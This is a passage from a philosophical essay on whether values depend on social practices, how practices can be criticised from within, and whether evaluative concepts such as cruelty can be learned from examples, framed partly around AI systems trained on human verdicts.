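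The exemption does not explain how to discover such a mistake, because it concerns whether a value exists, not whether people can recognise it. It also applies only partly to values like freedom, whose point depends largely on practices. A critic who says that an institution restricts freedom may therefore need a view about which pursuits matter, and may get that view from the surrounding culture. Even so, the exemption greatly limits the scope of the argument, since many of the most serious complaints about practices concern what they do to people.

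Step 5 now looks harmless, because the record of human practice covers many practices. Even if nobody could correctly use doctors' concept of tact against doctors, a system could criticise them using the concept of deceit that people apply to merchants, or the concept of a person's freedom. The argument would hold only for a system trained on the record of a single practice whose participants never wrote about anything else.

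### The same dispute about justice

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether principles of justice depend on existing institutions. In *Justice and the Priority of Politics to Morality* (2008), Andrea Sangiovanni argued for what philosophers call practice-dependence, the view that the content, scope and justification of a conception of justice depend on the practices it is meant to govern. *Practice-dependent political theory and the boundaries of political imagination* (Favara, 2016) traces the name to Aaron James, whose *Constructing justice for existing practice* (2006) interpreted John Rawls's theory of justice as reasoning from existing practices.

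Practice-dependence is about how to justify principles of justice, whereas Raz's thesis is about how certain values come to exist. Raz holds that the condition of not being treated unjustly does not depend on a practice. But critics have objected that both views favour the status quo.

Lægaard (2019), in *The role of interpretation of existing practice in normative political argument*, distinguishes two ways facts can matter to justice. Facts are clearly relevant when people apply a principle. Utilitarians, for example, need to know which policy would maximise total welfare. The claim that facts about a practice help justify the principle itself is much more controversial. Sangiovanni makes this claim about economic equality. He argues that fellow citizens owe one another an equal share because they jointly sustain the legal order that protects them and secures their property. On his view,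 people who don't share a state are not related in this way, so they don't have the same demanding duties to one another.

The approach is attractive because a principle that works in one setting can fail in another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended socialism with the example of a camping trip on which everyone helps because others need it, without expecting a return. *Recover it from the facts as we know them* (Jubb, 2016) describes Miriam Ronzoni's criticism of the example. Camping trips are short and voluntary, and the campers want much the same thing. Families last a lifetime and are hard to leave, so their members need some protection from one another's demands. A principle that suits the trip may be oppressive in a family, and citizens also often have conflicting interests.

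According to Favara, Sangiovanni took the three stages of his method from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. First, the theorist identifies a practice in terms that most people accept. She then interprets its point, considering both the goods it provides and the reasons participants have for complying with it. Finally, she chooses the principles that would let the practice fully achieve that point.

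Critics say that a theorist who followed this method could never reject the point of the practice itself. If she applied it to duelling, she might demand better-matched pistols and more honest seconds, but apparently not an end to duels. Julius (2014), in *Practice independence*, asks more generally how our actual practices help settle what we should go on to do.

Defenders of practice-dependence have several answers. Favara notes that when a practice falls short of its own purpose, the method requires people to reform it, and sometimes to create new practices that would serve the purpose better. Jubb adds that practices may conflict internally or with one another, as the official egalitarianism of the United States conflicted with the racial hierarchies in its laws. Ronzoni argues in this way that the international order places excessive burdens on states because it is too weakly regulated.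 These answers allow criticism of practices that fail or conflict, but not of a coherent practice that achieves a bad purpose.

Jubb says that practice-dependent theorists can condemn basic moral failures without much interpretation. Sangiovanni holds that an institution cannot be just if it survives only through systematic, unmediated coercion, because its terms must at least be justifiable to everyone who takes part. This requirement would condemn a slave plantation however well it achieved its purpose. But it applies to every institution, whatever its purpose, so the theorist seems to be relying on a standard that does not come from the practice. *Out of Practice* (2024) makes this objection more generally, arguing that standard practice-dependent views cannot explain how we can criticise our practices without becoming practice-independent. It proposes that justice is a purpose of politics,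 as beauty is of art, rather than an external constraint.

The objection is probably correct but less damaging than it sounds. Jubb says that practice-dependent theorists need not deny that more abstract principles exist. Lægaard reports that by 2016 Sangiovanni had come to see practice-dependence and practice-independence as two ways of applying higher-level principles to practices. On this view, general principles let the theorist stand back from a practice, and the practice helps to determine what those principles require within it. Critics of the status quo can accept this, but it makes practice-dependence only part of a theory of justice.

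Jubb also questions how much distance a critic needs, on the grounds that Cohen's argument failed because camping trips are too unlike ordinary life. This shows that a critic should know the practice well, but not that the practice's purpose should determine the standard she uses.

The way theorists interpret practices may still favour existing institutions. An interpreter using Sangiovanni's method assumes that an institution's parts work together to serve a single purpose. Lægaard tests this assumption on Denmark's treatment of religious communities. The Danish constitution establishes a church and provides for statutes to regulate it and other religions, but parliament never passed a systematic law. Administrators gradually developed the criteria for approving other communities. The established church receives a church tax from its members and money from general taxation, while other recognised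 communities receive tax exemptions but no direct support. An interpreter who has to find a single purpose in this arrangement may make it seem more coherent than it is. Lægaard concludes that practice-dependence is problematic, but would keep many of its insights within reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

Bernard Williams's account of liberty, which Jubb treats as practice-dependent, rules out one complaint about existing practice. Williams held that competition for scarce positions does not count as a loss of liberty in a modern commercial society, because it is integral to that kind of society. Jubb thinks this is sensible, since people who object to competition as such are calling for the abolition of the world we live in. But some critics do want a different kind of society. Under Williams's account,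 they can still object that competition is harmful or unfair, but not that it takes away liberty.

### Which accounts support steps 2 to 4

Practice-dependence comes closest to step 4 when its defenders let participants judge which interpretation is correct. El Kholi (2013), in *Practice-Based Justice*, gives one reason to do so, which is that a practice may have several equally coherent interpretations. For example, both Michael Walzer's decentralised socialism and Robert Nozick's libertarianism might fit Americans' basic beliefs about their institutions. Walzer therefore counts an interpretation as valid only if participants regard it as an accurate account of what they do together. El Kholi calls views based on shared cultural practices cultural conventionalism and views based on social and political institutions, such as Sangiovanni's, institutionalism. Cultural conventionalism gives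 participants a veto, though a critic may persuade them to accept an interpretation they had not considered.

| Account | Practice settles what a concept covers (step 2) | Participants' approval does the settling (step 3) | Settled verdicts are immune (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionalism about a good | Yes, so far as the good is conventional | Yes, to the same extent | Yes, to the same extent |
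| Radical relativism | Yes, within each society | Yes | Shared standards are; verdicts based on factual errors are not |
| Cultural conventionalism about justice | Yes | Largely | Only until participants accept a new interpretation |
| Institutionalism about justice | Partly | No, the practice's interpreted purpose does | No |
| Raz's social dependence | Partly and loosely | No | No |

Even conventionalism supports the argument for only a few goods. Raz observes that hardly any goods are purely conventional, since people also give flowers for their scent and colour. Radical relativism would support the argument for far more goods, but it makes criticism of other societies difficult, which Raz regards as a defect. The claim that values depend on practices implies neither theory, so anyone defending steps 2 to 4 has to argue for one of them. In *Practice Theory as a Tool*, the philosopher Sally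 Haslanger combines an account of society based on practices with the view that critical theory can and should be strongly normative, and so accepts neither the conservative conclusion nor a value-free method.

### A separate argument from training

People may also expect a machine to repeat existing verdicts because of how it is trained, whatever the nature of value. If developers reward a system whenever its answer agrees with a recorded human verdict, training makes it better at agreeing with such verdicts. If some of those verdicts are mistaken, the system will earn more reward by repeating the mistakes than by correcting them.

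This argument would apply equally to arithmetic. If a teacher marks sums with an answer key that contains errors, pupils who copy the key will score higher than pupils who add correctly, but that does not make the truths of arithmetic depend on the key. Similarly, Oken's physicians would probably have marked a system down for recommending candour even if the duty to tell patients the truth were independent of every practice.

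Refuting steps 2 to 4 therefore does not rebut the argument from training. A developer could weaken that argument by changing the judges or the rewards, without settling any question about value. Even if steps 2 to 4 were true, a developer could still get a system to criticise the practice by rewarding it for attacking existing norms, though its criticisms would be incorrect.

The argument from training has a gap too, because the answers that earn a reward don't fully determine what a system learns in order to give them. A pupil might learn to add from an answer key with only a few errors, and then disagree with the key where it is wrong. Recorded verdicts also include those of dissenters. A model that learns to predict the writings of Worthington Hooker, the nineteenth-century doctor who opposed lying to patients, has to produce criticism of other doctors. So the argument shows what training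 encourages, but we need experiments to find out what a particular system has learned.

A system that predicted every verdict correctly might still not understand the value behind them. Raz says we cannot expect people to reach a correct view of a value's nature by examining the practice that sustains it. A system that had learned everything about the villagers who sing to protect their harvest could repeat their explanation and predict which performances they would praise. But it would have to consider the music and the fellowship, as well as the villagers' opinions of them, to discover that the singing is good for some other reason.

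## How a practice can be criticised by its own standards

Most people who criticise a practice learned their standards from the people they are criticising. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that this is not a disadvantage, and that most of history's social critics worked this way. Internal criticism draws on standards, reasons or conflicts already present in a practice. Critics have used these in several ways, only some of which change the standards.

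### Extending a standard to people it left out

A critic can take a standard that people already profess and apply it to a group they have excluded. French opponents of the Algerian war of independence could appeal to national self-determination. Walzer says the idea was already theirs, and that the leaders of the Algerian independence movement, the FLN, had learned it in France. The critics only had to extend it to Algerians. Walzer thinks that moral progress, where we can recognise it, has more to do with including people under old principles than with discovering new ones.

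People usually have a reason for an exemption, though, and the critic has to rebut it. French governments maintained that Algeria was part of France, so there was no separate nation to determine its own future. A critic could accept this and reply that Algerians should then have had the same political rights as other French citizens. But under a 1947 law, a mainly European electorate chose as many members of the Algerian Assembly as the far larger Muslim electorate did.

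This kind of argument changes people's verdicts but not their principle, so a system that could argue only this way would still apply the participants' standards without revising them.

### Reinterpreting the point of a practice

Defenders of religious persecution said that it saved souls. In his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke answered that God accepts only faith and inward sincerity, so forcing a man to worship in a particular way cannot save him. Walzer points out that Locke relied here on the old Protestant doctrine of salvation by faith, not on the newer language of natural rights. Locke was asking his readers to reconsider what they already meant by salvation.

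Locke's argument worked only against people who persecuted for the reason he attacked, not against those who persecuted heretics to protect the heretics' neighbours. The clergyman Jonas Proast also replied in 1690 that force might make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and so help them come to believe sincerely. Locke himself opposed tolerating atheists.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin gives a general account of this kind of argument. He imagines a society in which courtesy requires peasants to take off their hats to nobles. At first people follow the rule without asking why. Later they come to think that courtesy has a point, perhaps to show respect, and that what it requires depends on this point. Someone can then argue that people deserve respect for their merit rather than their rank, so peasants need not take off their hats to nobles just because they are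 nobles. Dworkin thinks that an interpretation must fit the practice well enough to count as an interpretation of it, and that the best of those that fit is the one that shows the practice in its best light.

This second test gives the critic much of her power, but it makes her criticism less purely internal. People's past conduct can show which accounts of courtesy fit, but not which of two fitting accounts is morally better. She has to decide that by her own judgement of what is worth respecting. Her opponents have to do the same, so they can't dismiss her conclusion merely because it draws on more than past conduct.

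### When rival interpretations are both correct

Dworkin thought there is usually one best interpretation, even in hard cases. Raz disagrees, at least about cultural values, because a practice may not support one standard of excellence over another. He calls this underdetermination. For example, two people may agree that loyalty and candour both make a friendship better, but disagree about which matters more when a friend asks for praise he hasn't earned. The practice of friendship may not support either view over the other.

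Raz argues that working out the most coherent idealised version of the practice may not settle the matter, because the practice may not contain enough to favour one way of completing it over the others.

Raz thinks that the two sides often cannot just recognise that the case is vague and give up the argument. Neither side was appealing to the practice, so its leaving the matter open gives neither a reason to withdraw. There may also be no position between them to retreat to. Raz compares such accounts to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. With some effort, a person can appreciate what someone else sees in it, though only one way of seeing it may feel natural to her.

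Raz holds that an explanation is an interpretation only if an incompatible explanation could also be correct. Correct explanations of how genes determine eye colour must be compatible with one another, so they are not interpretations. Raz still thinks that some interpretations are plainly wrong and others are worse than their rivals, so interpretation is not a matter of taste.

Raz uses underdetermination to explain how values can change without anyone noticing. In one process, people like a variation on the norm, and it catches on and becomes the standard for a new norm. In the other, one of several equally good interpretations becomes widely accepted and alters the practice, so the new standard settles what the old one left open. People often cannot tell which process has occurred. Raz says the early Victorian novel developed into the mid-Victorian novel as the standard for judging novels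 shifted along with the practice. He is cautious about deliberate revolutions, because a new form of value takes shape only through many repeated actions and usually turns out rather different from the vision that inspired it.

This means that if a critic's interpretation prevails through the second process, later generations may say that she was right and her opponents were wrong, when in fact both were right at the time. Her success would not show that she had discovered a mistake. We can accept this about novels, but it would be disturbing to say the same of slavery. But Raz's argument here is only about cultural values, and he does not regard the worth of persons as one.

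### Conflicts between practices

In the eighth century BCE, the prophet Amos used the Israelites' own religion to condemn merchants who kept the Sabbath but were impatient for it to end so that they could go back to cheating the poor with false measures. According to Deuteronomy, one purpose of the Sabbath was to let servants rest as well as their masters. Walzer reads Amos as concluding that the laws against oppression took precedence over the laws of the Sabbath. Karl Marx noticed a similar conflict in England, where people who professed to honour the Sabbath defended a seven-day working week.

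When two practices conflict, people cannot fully honour both, but the conflict does not show which should give way. Amaziah, the priest at Beth-El, could have cited texts in favour of ceremony and sacrifice. Walzer takes his failure to do so as a kind of admission that Amos had described their religion convincingly, but an opponent's silence is weak evidence. Amos had a better argument from the story of the exodus, which was that a God who had freed the Israelites from bondage would hardly be satisfied with sacrifices from people who were now buying the poor for silver.

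Some commentators think Amos had an easier task than modern critics because Israel had an unusually coherent moral tradition. Walzer replies that the tradition was contentious and pluralistic, and that it became coherent later largely because the prophets chose what to emphasise. If he is right, a disorderly record can help a critic by giving her more to choose from.

### Problems that a tradition cannot solve

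A tradition can also fail by its own standards. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre says that a tradition of enquiry enters an epistemological crisis when its methods stop making progress on problems that its members think important. He had earlier used astronomy as an example. Ptolemaic astronomers held that the heavenly bodies moved uniformly in circles, but to predict the planets' positions well, they had to let a planet move uniformly about a point other than the centre of its circle. Copernicus could therefore object to their system on their own principles.

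To end such a crisis, MacIntyre says, people need new concepts or theories that solve the problem, explain why the tradition could not solve it before, and preserve some continuity with its earlier beliefs. Sometimes these come from a rival tradition, and then people have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is superior. MacIntyre's main example of a successful resolution is Thomas Aquinas's combination of Augustinian theology with Aristotle's philosophy in the thirteenth century. MacIntyre thinks this overcame difficulties neither tradition could have overcome alone.

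Failure is harder to establish in ethics than in astronomy. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse for the wrong day, everyone can see the mistake, but defenders of a moral tradition can often deny that a problem matters. Criticising a practice by its own standards works best when the practice is meant to produce results that others can check, as when doctors claimed that they protected patients by not telling them they had cancer.

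### Naming a wrong

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who had no name for the wrong she had suffered. Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her. The strain made her ill, and she left after the university failed to transfer her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to describe what had happened and gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The authorities refused her claim. Wood later told her story to a group of women at Cornell, who found that they had all had similar experiences. They considered names such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before choosing "sexual harassment".

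Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a gap in a society's shared ways of understanding harms people who have had too little part in shaping them. On her account, neither Wood nor the professor had an adequate concept for what he was doing, but only Wood suffered from the lack.

The women built the concept from what they already knew about harassment and coercion, and from their views about how people should behave at work. By comparing their experiences, they learned that what had happened to each of them was common, which gave them a reason to treat the incidents as one kind of wrong. The philosopher Rebecca Mason has objected to Fricker that people in Wood's position may understand their treatment well among themselves even when wider society has no word for it.

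In either case, a critic would have needed to hear from the women themselves. A system that learned only from the benefit office's files would have learned that Wood left for personal reasons.

### Whether criticism from within can change its own standards

Walzer argues that critics keep finding standards to use because a ruling group has to justify itself to the people it rules, and so professes ideals that it will not live up to. For the middle classes who supported the French Revolution, for example, equality meant mainly equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word also had broader meanings that appealed to poorer people, and radicals later used those meanings to criticise capitalism. Walzer's explanation is plausible where rulers need some consent, but it gives less reason to expect useful ideals where they can rely on force.

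Walzer compares the detached critic to an imperial judge who applies principles he learned abroad to a backward colony. He prefers the local judge, who argues with people he regards as fellows. In his view, a critic needs some distance from power but little from her society, and "critical distance is measured in inches". He uses Jean-Paul Sartre as a cautionary example, because Sartre bravely opposed the Algerian war but seemed incapable of criticising the FLN once he had committed himself to it.

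Walzer argues that we can't find the best interpretation of a morality by surveying everyone's opinions, any more than we can find the best reading of a poem by combining its readers' responses. But he still makes a criticism's success depend on participants' approval, so a critic they reject can only argue again. This is a weakness in his account, because people whom a practice has taught to expect little may reject an accurate criticism of it.

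In *Towards an immanent critique of forms of life*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2015) understands forms of life, which are bundles of practices such as family life or a market economy, as historical attempts to solve problems. She finds standards for criticising them in how they try to solve those problems. According to Krüger, in *Symposium zu Rahel Jaeggi*, she thinks that merely internal criticism tends towards relativism and cannot take people beyond the framework they started from. Her alternative, immanent criticism, uses standards that both belong to a context and go beyond it.

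Marx's account of the labour market, on which Jaeggi draws, shows the difference between internal and immanent criticism. Employers and workers meet there as free and equal parties to a contract. An internal critic might complain that some employers cheat. An immanent critic would say that even when nobody cheats, workers may have no real choice but to accept poor terms. The market depends on a standard of freedom that it also undermines, so enforcing the standard more strictly will not solve the problem. People would have to change both the labour market and their idea of freedom, perhaps by requiring that workers have an acceptable alternative.

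Walzer and Jaeggi differ less sharply than they seem to. *What is Immanent Critique?* counts Walzer among the immanent critics, and distinguishes them from people who accept a more relativistic form of internal criticism. This seems fair, since Amos, as Walzer reads him, revised a tradition as well as reminding people of it. The two differ more over what makes a revision an improvement. Walzer leaves that to further argument, whereas Jaeggi, like MacIntyre, asks whether the revision solves a problem that people could not solve before. But *Kritik von Lebensformen*, a review of Jaeggi's book of the same name, points out that what people regard as a problem or a solution depends on the form of life they already have.

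Fraser (2023) argues in *The Limits of Immanent Critique* that the prospects for such criticism are bleak because it requires an implausible account of society, a flawed account of normativity, or both. A critic who holds the labour market to a standard of freedom, for example, has to show that freedom is part of how the market works and not just something its defenders talk about. She then has to explain why this gives anyone a reason to care about freedom, since the pursuit of profit is also part of how the market works.

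These difficulties are serious for a critic who wants all her authority to come from the practice, but they matter less to one who starts from its standards and revises them using anything else she knows.

### A coherent but vicious practice

The Spanish missionaries who condemned Aztec human sacrifice appealed sometimes to Catholic doctrine, which the Aztecs had no reason to accept, and sometimes to natural law. Walzer thinks the argument from natural law may have been right, although the Aztecs probably did not understand it. He holds that almost every society recognises a minimal code against murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, and that a stranger can appeal to this code without first converting anyone. He notes that the Spaniards used the argument largely to justify conquest.

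A critic raised among the Aztecs would have had other arguments. If priests killed people to keep the sun on its course, as historians commonly report, they acted on a false belief. People also probably agreed less about human sacrifice than a description of Aztec religion would suggest. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria observed that most of the victims, such as children, died against their will.

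These arguments would fail against some imaginable practices. Suppose a people kill captives because they admire the ceremony. They have no false beliefs about what it achieves, and they value nothing that conflicts with it. They know the captives object, and they don't care. Dworkin allowed that an interpreter may have to conclude that a practice has no decent justification. That seems the right conclusion here, but the critic would reach it through her own judgement about killing, not from anything the killers accept.

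### A society that does not reflect

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams imagined a "hypertraditional society" that is as homogeneous and unreflective as possible. Its members use thick concepts confidently but have never asked whether they should have them. For example, they might all agree about which acts are disrespectful to an elder without ever having wondered whether elders deserve special respect.

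Williams asks whether such people have ethical knowledge. If we take them to be seeking a truth about values that holds for everyone, he thinks they do not, because they have never considered what their judgements imply about other ways of living. If we take their judgements to be part of their way of life, they can have knowledge, since they apply their concepts carefully and can correct one another's mistakes. Williams concludes that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, because once people ask whether they should live in this way, they may no longer be able to use the concepts in which they expressed what they knew.

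A critic in this society could at least correct misapplied concepts. She might also find conflicts, because people can face them without having reflected on their values. In Aeschylus's *Oresteia*, Orestes has a duty to avenge his father, but can do so only by killing his mother. However, she could not reinterpret the point of a norm by appealing to people's explanations of what it is for, because they have never given any.

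People who can state no reasons for a norm may also find it hard to defend. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre discusses Hawaiian taboos, one of which forbade men and women to eat together. The Polynesians whom Captain Cook's sailors met could not explain such taboos intelligibly to them. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in 1819. MacIntyre was struck by how easily he did so, though a cousin of the king led a short rebellion to defend them.

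### What realists and constructivists say

Moral realists hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone believes or values. On this view, it is wrong to kill the captives even if the killers' standards are perfectly coherent. But the killers, or a critic raised among them, would still need some way to find this out. A realist may answer that a captive's terror is evidence anyone can recognise, whatever concepts they have learned.

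Constructivists hold that moral truths depend in some way on the standpoint of beings who value things. Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in themselves. If she is right, the killers are inconsistent after all, and an internal critic can always appeal to that commitment. Sharon Street, a constructivist who follows Hume, rejects Korsgaard's argument. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, could have most reason to do it, though she thinks such a person would be very unlike any real human being.

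Korsgaard's answer would help a critic most, but it depends on the disputed step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. If that step fails, a vicious practice could be immune to internal criticism. Realists and Street would then disagree about whether the killers had any reason to stop. Actual practices are seldom immune in this way, because they usually involve false beliefs, competing standards or unwilling victims.

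### What a critic needs

The French had the idea of self-determination long before most of them applied it to Algeria, so having the ideas needed for a criticism does not ensure that anyone will make it. But a critic cannot begin without those ideas, and a written record may omit them.

| Kind of criticism | What the critic needs | How a written record may fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a standard to an exempted group | The standard as people profess it, and their reasons for the exemption | Nobody wrote down the reasons, because nobody had challenged the exemption |
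| Reinterpreting the point of a practice | People's statements of what it is for, and enough cases to test an interpretation | The record gives rules and verdicts without reasons |
| Using a conflict between practices | Knowledge of both practices and of people who take part in both | Different writers describe each practice and never compare them |
| Showing that a tradition fails by its own measure | What people expected the practice to achieve, and its actual consequences | Participants never checked the consequences, or misreported them |
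| Naming a wrong | Testimony from several of the people who suffered it | Officials recorded the incidents under another description, or not at all |

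## Whether evaluative concepts can be learned from examples

A critic who calls an accepted practice cruel is applying a familiar word to a case that most people think it does not cover. She can do this only if earlier cases have taught her how to apply the word to new ones. A system trained on human verdicts has to learn the same thing. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that an outsider to a practice may be unable to learn it, however many examples she collects.

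### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, rather than beliefs. If calling an act courageous only expressed admiration, it would be hard to explain how people can disagree about whether it was courageous. Non-cognitivists therefore often divide a thick concept such as courage into a neutral description, which people can disagree about, and an attitude towards whatever fits it.

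Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates the division with the Kumi, an imaginary people invented by the non-cognitivist Allan Gibbard. The Kumi call an act "gopa" when they see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, and then they glory in it. A visitor who found such killings appalling could still learn to use "gopa" perfectly, because she could recognise them without glorying in them. Blomberg argues that non-cognitivists need this division to treat moral talk as rational, so an argument against it threatens their whole position.

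McDowell's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative. This means that two acts cannot differ in whether they are cruel unless they also differ in some neutral respect, such as how much pain they caused or what the agent knew.
2. Supervenience does not guarantee that cruel acts resemble one another in any neutral respect. However many cruel acts we describe in neutral terms, those terms may not let us pick out all the cruel acts and nothing else.
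3. If there is no such grouping, an outsider who has only neutral descriptions of past cases has nothing to carry over to the next one.
4. If non-cognitivists could always divide a concept in two, an outsider could always learn which acts it covers from the descriptive part alone.
5. So the division may fail for some concepts. To master these, a person must at least try to understand why people in the practice care about the acts they group together.

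Simon Blackburn called the possibility in step 2 "shapelessness". The shape of a concept is the real similarity shared by all the things it covers and by nothing else. A concept is shapeless if nobody could state such a similarity in non-evaluative terms.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts step 1. If it is true, one could in principle list every possible cruel act, describing each in complete neutral detail, and say that an act is cruel if it matches an entry on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The list wouldn't help a learner either, since she has seen only a few of the entries.

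Step 2 is only a claim about what may be true. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice, and finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. Philosophers offer examples instead. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible ways of being cruel. She says we can see what these have in common, and why the pain of a spinal tap is different, only by using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin observes that refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but might be kind if her teeth are at risk, and that sharing it might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings.

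Croom imagines a man who slaps all the crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace. He shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but not courage, so that neutral description of courage fails. We can easily improve it by requiring some danger to the agent, since the babies pose none. But the new description would cover someone who risks his life to win a trivial bet, and many people would call him reckless. To exclude him, we would probably have to say that his goal wasn't worth the risk, which is an evaluation. Examples like these make shapelessness plausible, but they cannot show that no neutral description would ever work.

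### A claim about meaning and a claim about what a word covers

On a weaker reading of the shapelessness thesis, the meaning of an evaluative word contains no neutral way of grouping things. On a stronger reading, the things the word correctly applies to (its extension) share no neutral similarity, not even one that people might discover through further inquiry.

Hedonism shows how the weaker and stronger theses differ. Suppose that all pleasant things, and only pleasant things, are good in themselves. The weaker thesis would still be true of "good", because "good" does not mean "pleasant": people who understand both words disagree about hedonism. The stronger thesis would be false, because all good things would share the property of being pleasant.

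The weaker thesis is enough to show that nobody can translate "cruel" into neutral words. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis rules out only moral principles that are true by definition and reduce the moral to the non-moral.

Väyrynen points out that philosophers who draw larger conclusions need the stronger thesis. Non-cognitivists can accept the weaker one, because they don't have to say that the meaning of a moral word connects it with any neutral feature. Blackburn holds that people make this connection by moralising, and that bad people moralise badly without being confused about meaning. Reductive naturalists, who think that moral properties are identical with natural ones, can also accept the weaker thesis, because they can say that we discover the identity by investigation, as chemists discovered what water is. Moral particularists, who deny that principles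 linking natural features to moral ones can codify morality, need the stronger thesis, because such a principle could be true without being part of what any word means.

If only the weaker thesis is true, a learner who did not understand "cruel" might still find out what cruel acts have in common by studying enough of them. Only the stronger thesis implies that there is no neutral similarity for her to find. The Encyclopedia adds that philosophers could not settle whether the stronger thesis is true just by reflecting on moral concepts and the meanings of evaluative words. If so, they cannot show by analysis alone that such a learner must fail.

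### The argument from finite learners

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin by observing how much our verdicts depend on descriptive information. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we may think she acted wrongly. If we then learn that she broke it to save a life, we may decide she was right, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we may return to our first opinion.

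Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument about learning. People meet only a limited number of examples of any concept, yet they go on to apply it correctly to new cases, so they cannot have learned each case separately. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the things the concept covers have something in common and that people have learned to recognise it, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it. If this is true of "cruel", cruel acts have a shape, meaning something in common of this kind.

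Games seem to be a counterexample. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that no feature is common to all games, and that they share only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that overlapping similarities still make a pattern. In Tsu's version of the example, G1, G2, G3 and G4 are all the games there are. G1 and G2 share a feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3. We can fill in the letters with familiar games:

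| Game | F1: uses a ball | F2: has opponents | F3: takes place on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: throwing a ball at a wall | Yes | No | No |
| G2: tennis | Yes | Yes | No |
| G3: chess | No | Yes | Yes |
| G4: patience, played with cards | No | No | Yes |

No feature belongs to all four games, but each game has at least one of F1, F2 and F3. The games therefore share the property of having F1 or F2 or F3, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith call a disjunctive commonality.

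Anyone can invent a property that all four games share, such as being G1 or G2 or G3 or G4, which is only a list. Tsu accepts that this property is trivial but thinks that having F1 or F2 or F3 may not be. This seems right, because the second property can be used to classify new cases. It correctly counts billiards as a game, but it also wrongly counts a lawsuit, which has opponents, and leaves out hopscotch played alone. People who know what games are classify both of these correctly, so they must have learned something more complicated. The example shows that things can form a pattern without sharing a single feature, but it doesn't show which pattern people actually use.

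A learner needs more than examples to work out which other acts are cruel. Suppose that acts differ only in ten neutral features, each either present or absent. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible kinds of act, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into cruel and not cruel. Someone who has learned the correct verdict on 100 kinds can rule out most of these sortings, but 2⁹²⁴ still fit what she has learned. Any kind she has not seen is cruel in exactly half of the remaining sortings.

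A learner can apply a concept correctly to new cases only if she tends to favour some ways of sorting them over others, and the correct way is among those she favours. Successful learning therefore depends on a fit between the pattern and the learner. Jackson, Pettit and Smith explain people's success mainly by the pattern, but their opponents can explain it by the learners' own tendencies.

### Replies from Garfield, Dancy and Tsu

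Jay Garfield replied that if people learn a concept by finding a commonality, the commonality must be short and clear enough for human minds to learn. Somebody should then have been able to state it, but hardly anyone has even tried to state one for games. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people follow many patterns they cannot state. The Encyclopedia gives the example of grammar, which has rules even though a speaker can just "see" that a sentence is wrong. Garfield makes a stronger objection when he asks how people could learn an enormously complex pattern at all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that people do so, but do not explain how.

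Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, considered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). The charge is that people learn moral concepts from instances, and that these instances must be similar in ways that only a believer in general principles can accept. Dancy argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Tsu reports that Dancy relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins. On Rosch's theory, people learn the features of typical birds, not something that all birds share. Someone might similarly learn "cruel" from a few typical cases of cruelty.

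But closeness to a typical case is also a pattern. If we could measure in neutral terms how much an act resembles kicking a dog, the acts that resembled it enough would have a neutral shape, though one with vague boundaries. Birds also share an ancestry, so the response times are evidence of how people recognise birds, not of what makes something a bird. Dancy's reply counts against the claim that learners must find a feature shared by every case, but not against the claim that they must find some pattern.

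Tsu's own defence of shapelessness draws on McDowell's idea that cases may belong together because of how people respond to them. In one of Tsu's examples, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, and Chinese observers recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch him several times and notice everything the performances have in common, but still have no idea why they count as piety or, presumably, what else would. On this view, she lacks the local people's way of seeing things. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) takes this further, arguing that speakers, by seeing things as similar, help to create the patterns in how they use words.

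Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from the platitude that predicates apply because of how things are. They say that if right acts had no pattern in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. Tsu replies that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu also points out that things are similar only by some measure. Two green stones may be alike to a carver and quite different to a chemist, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not say which measure they mean.

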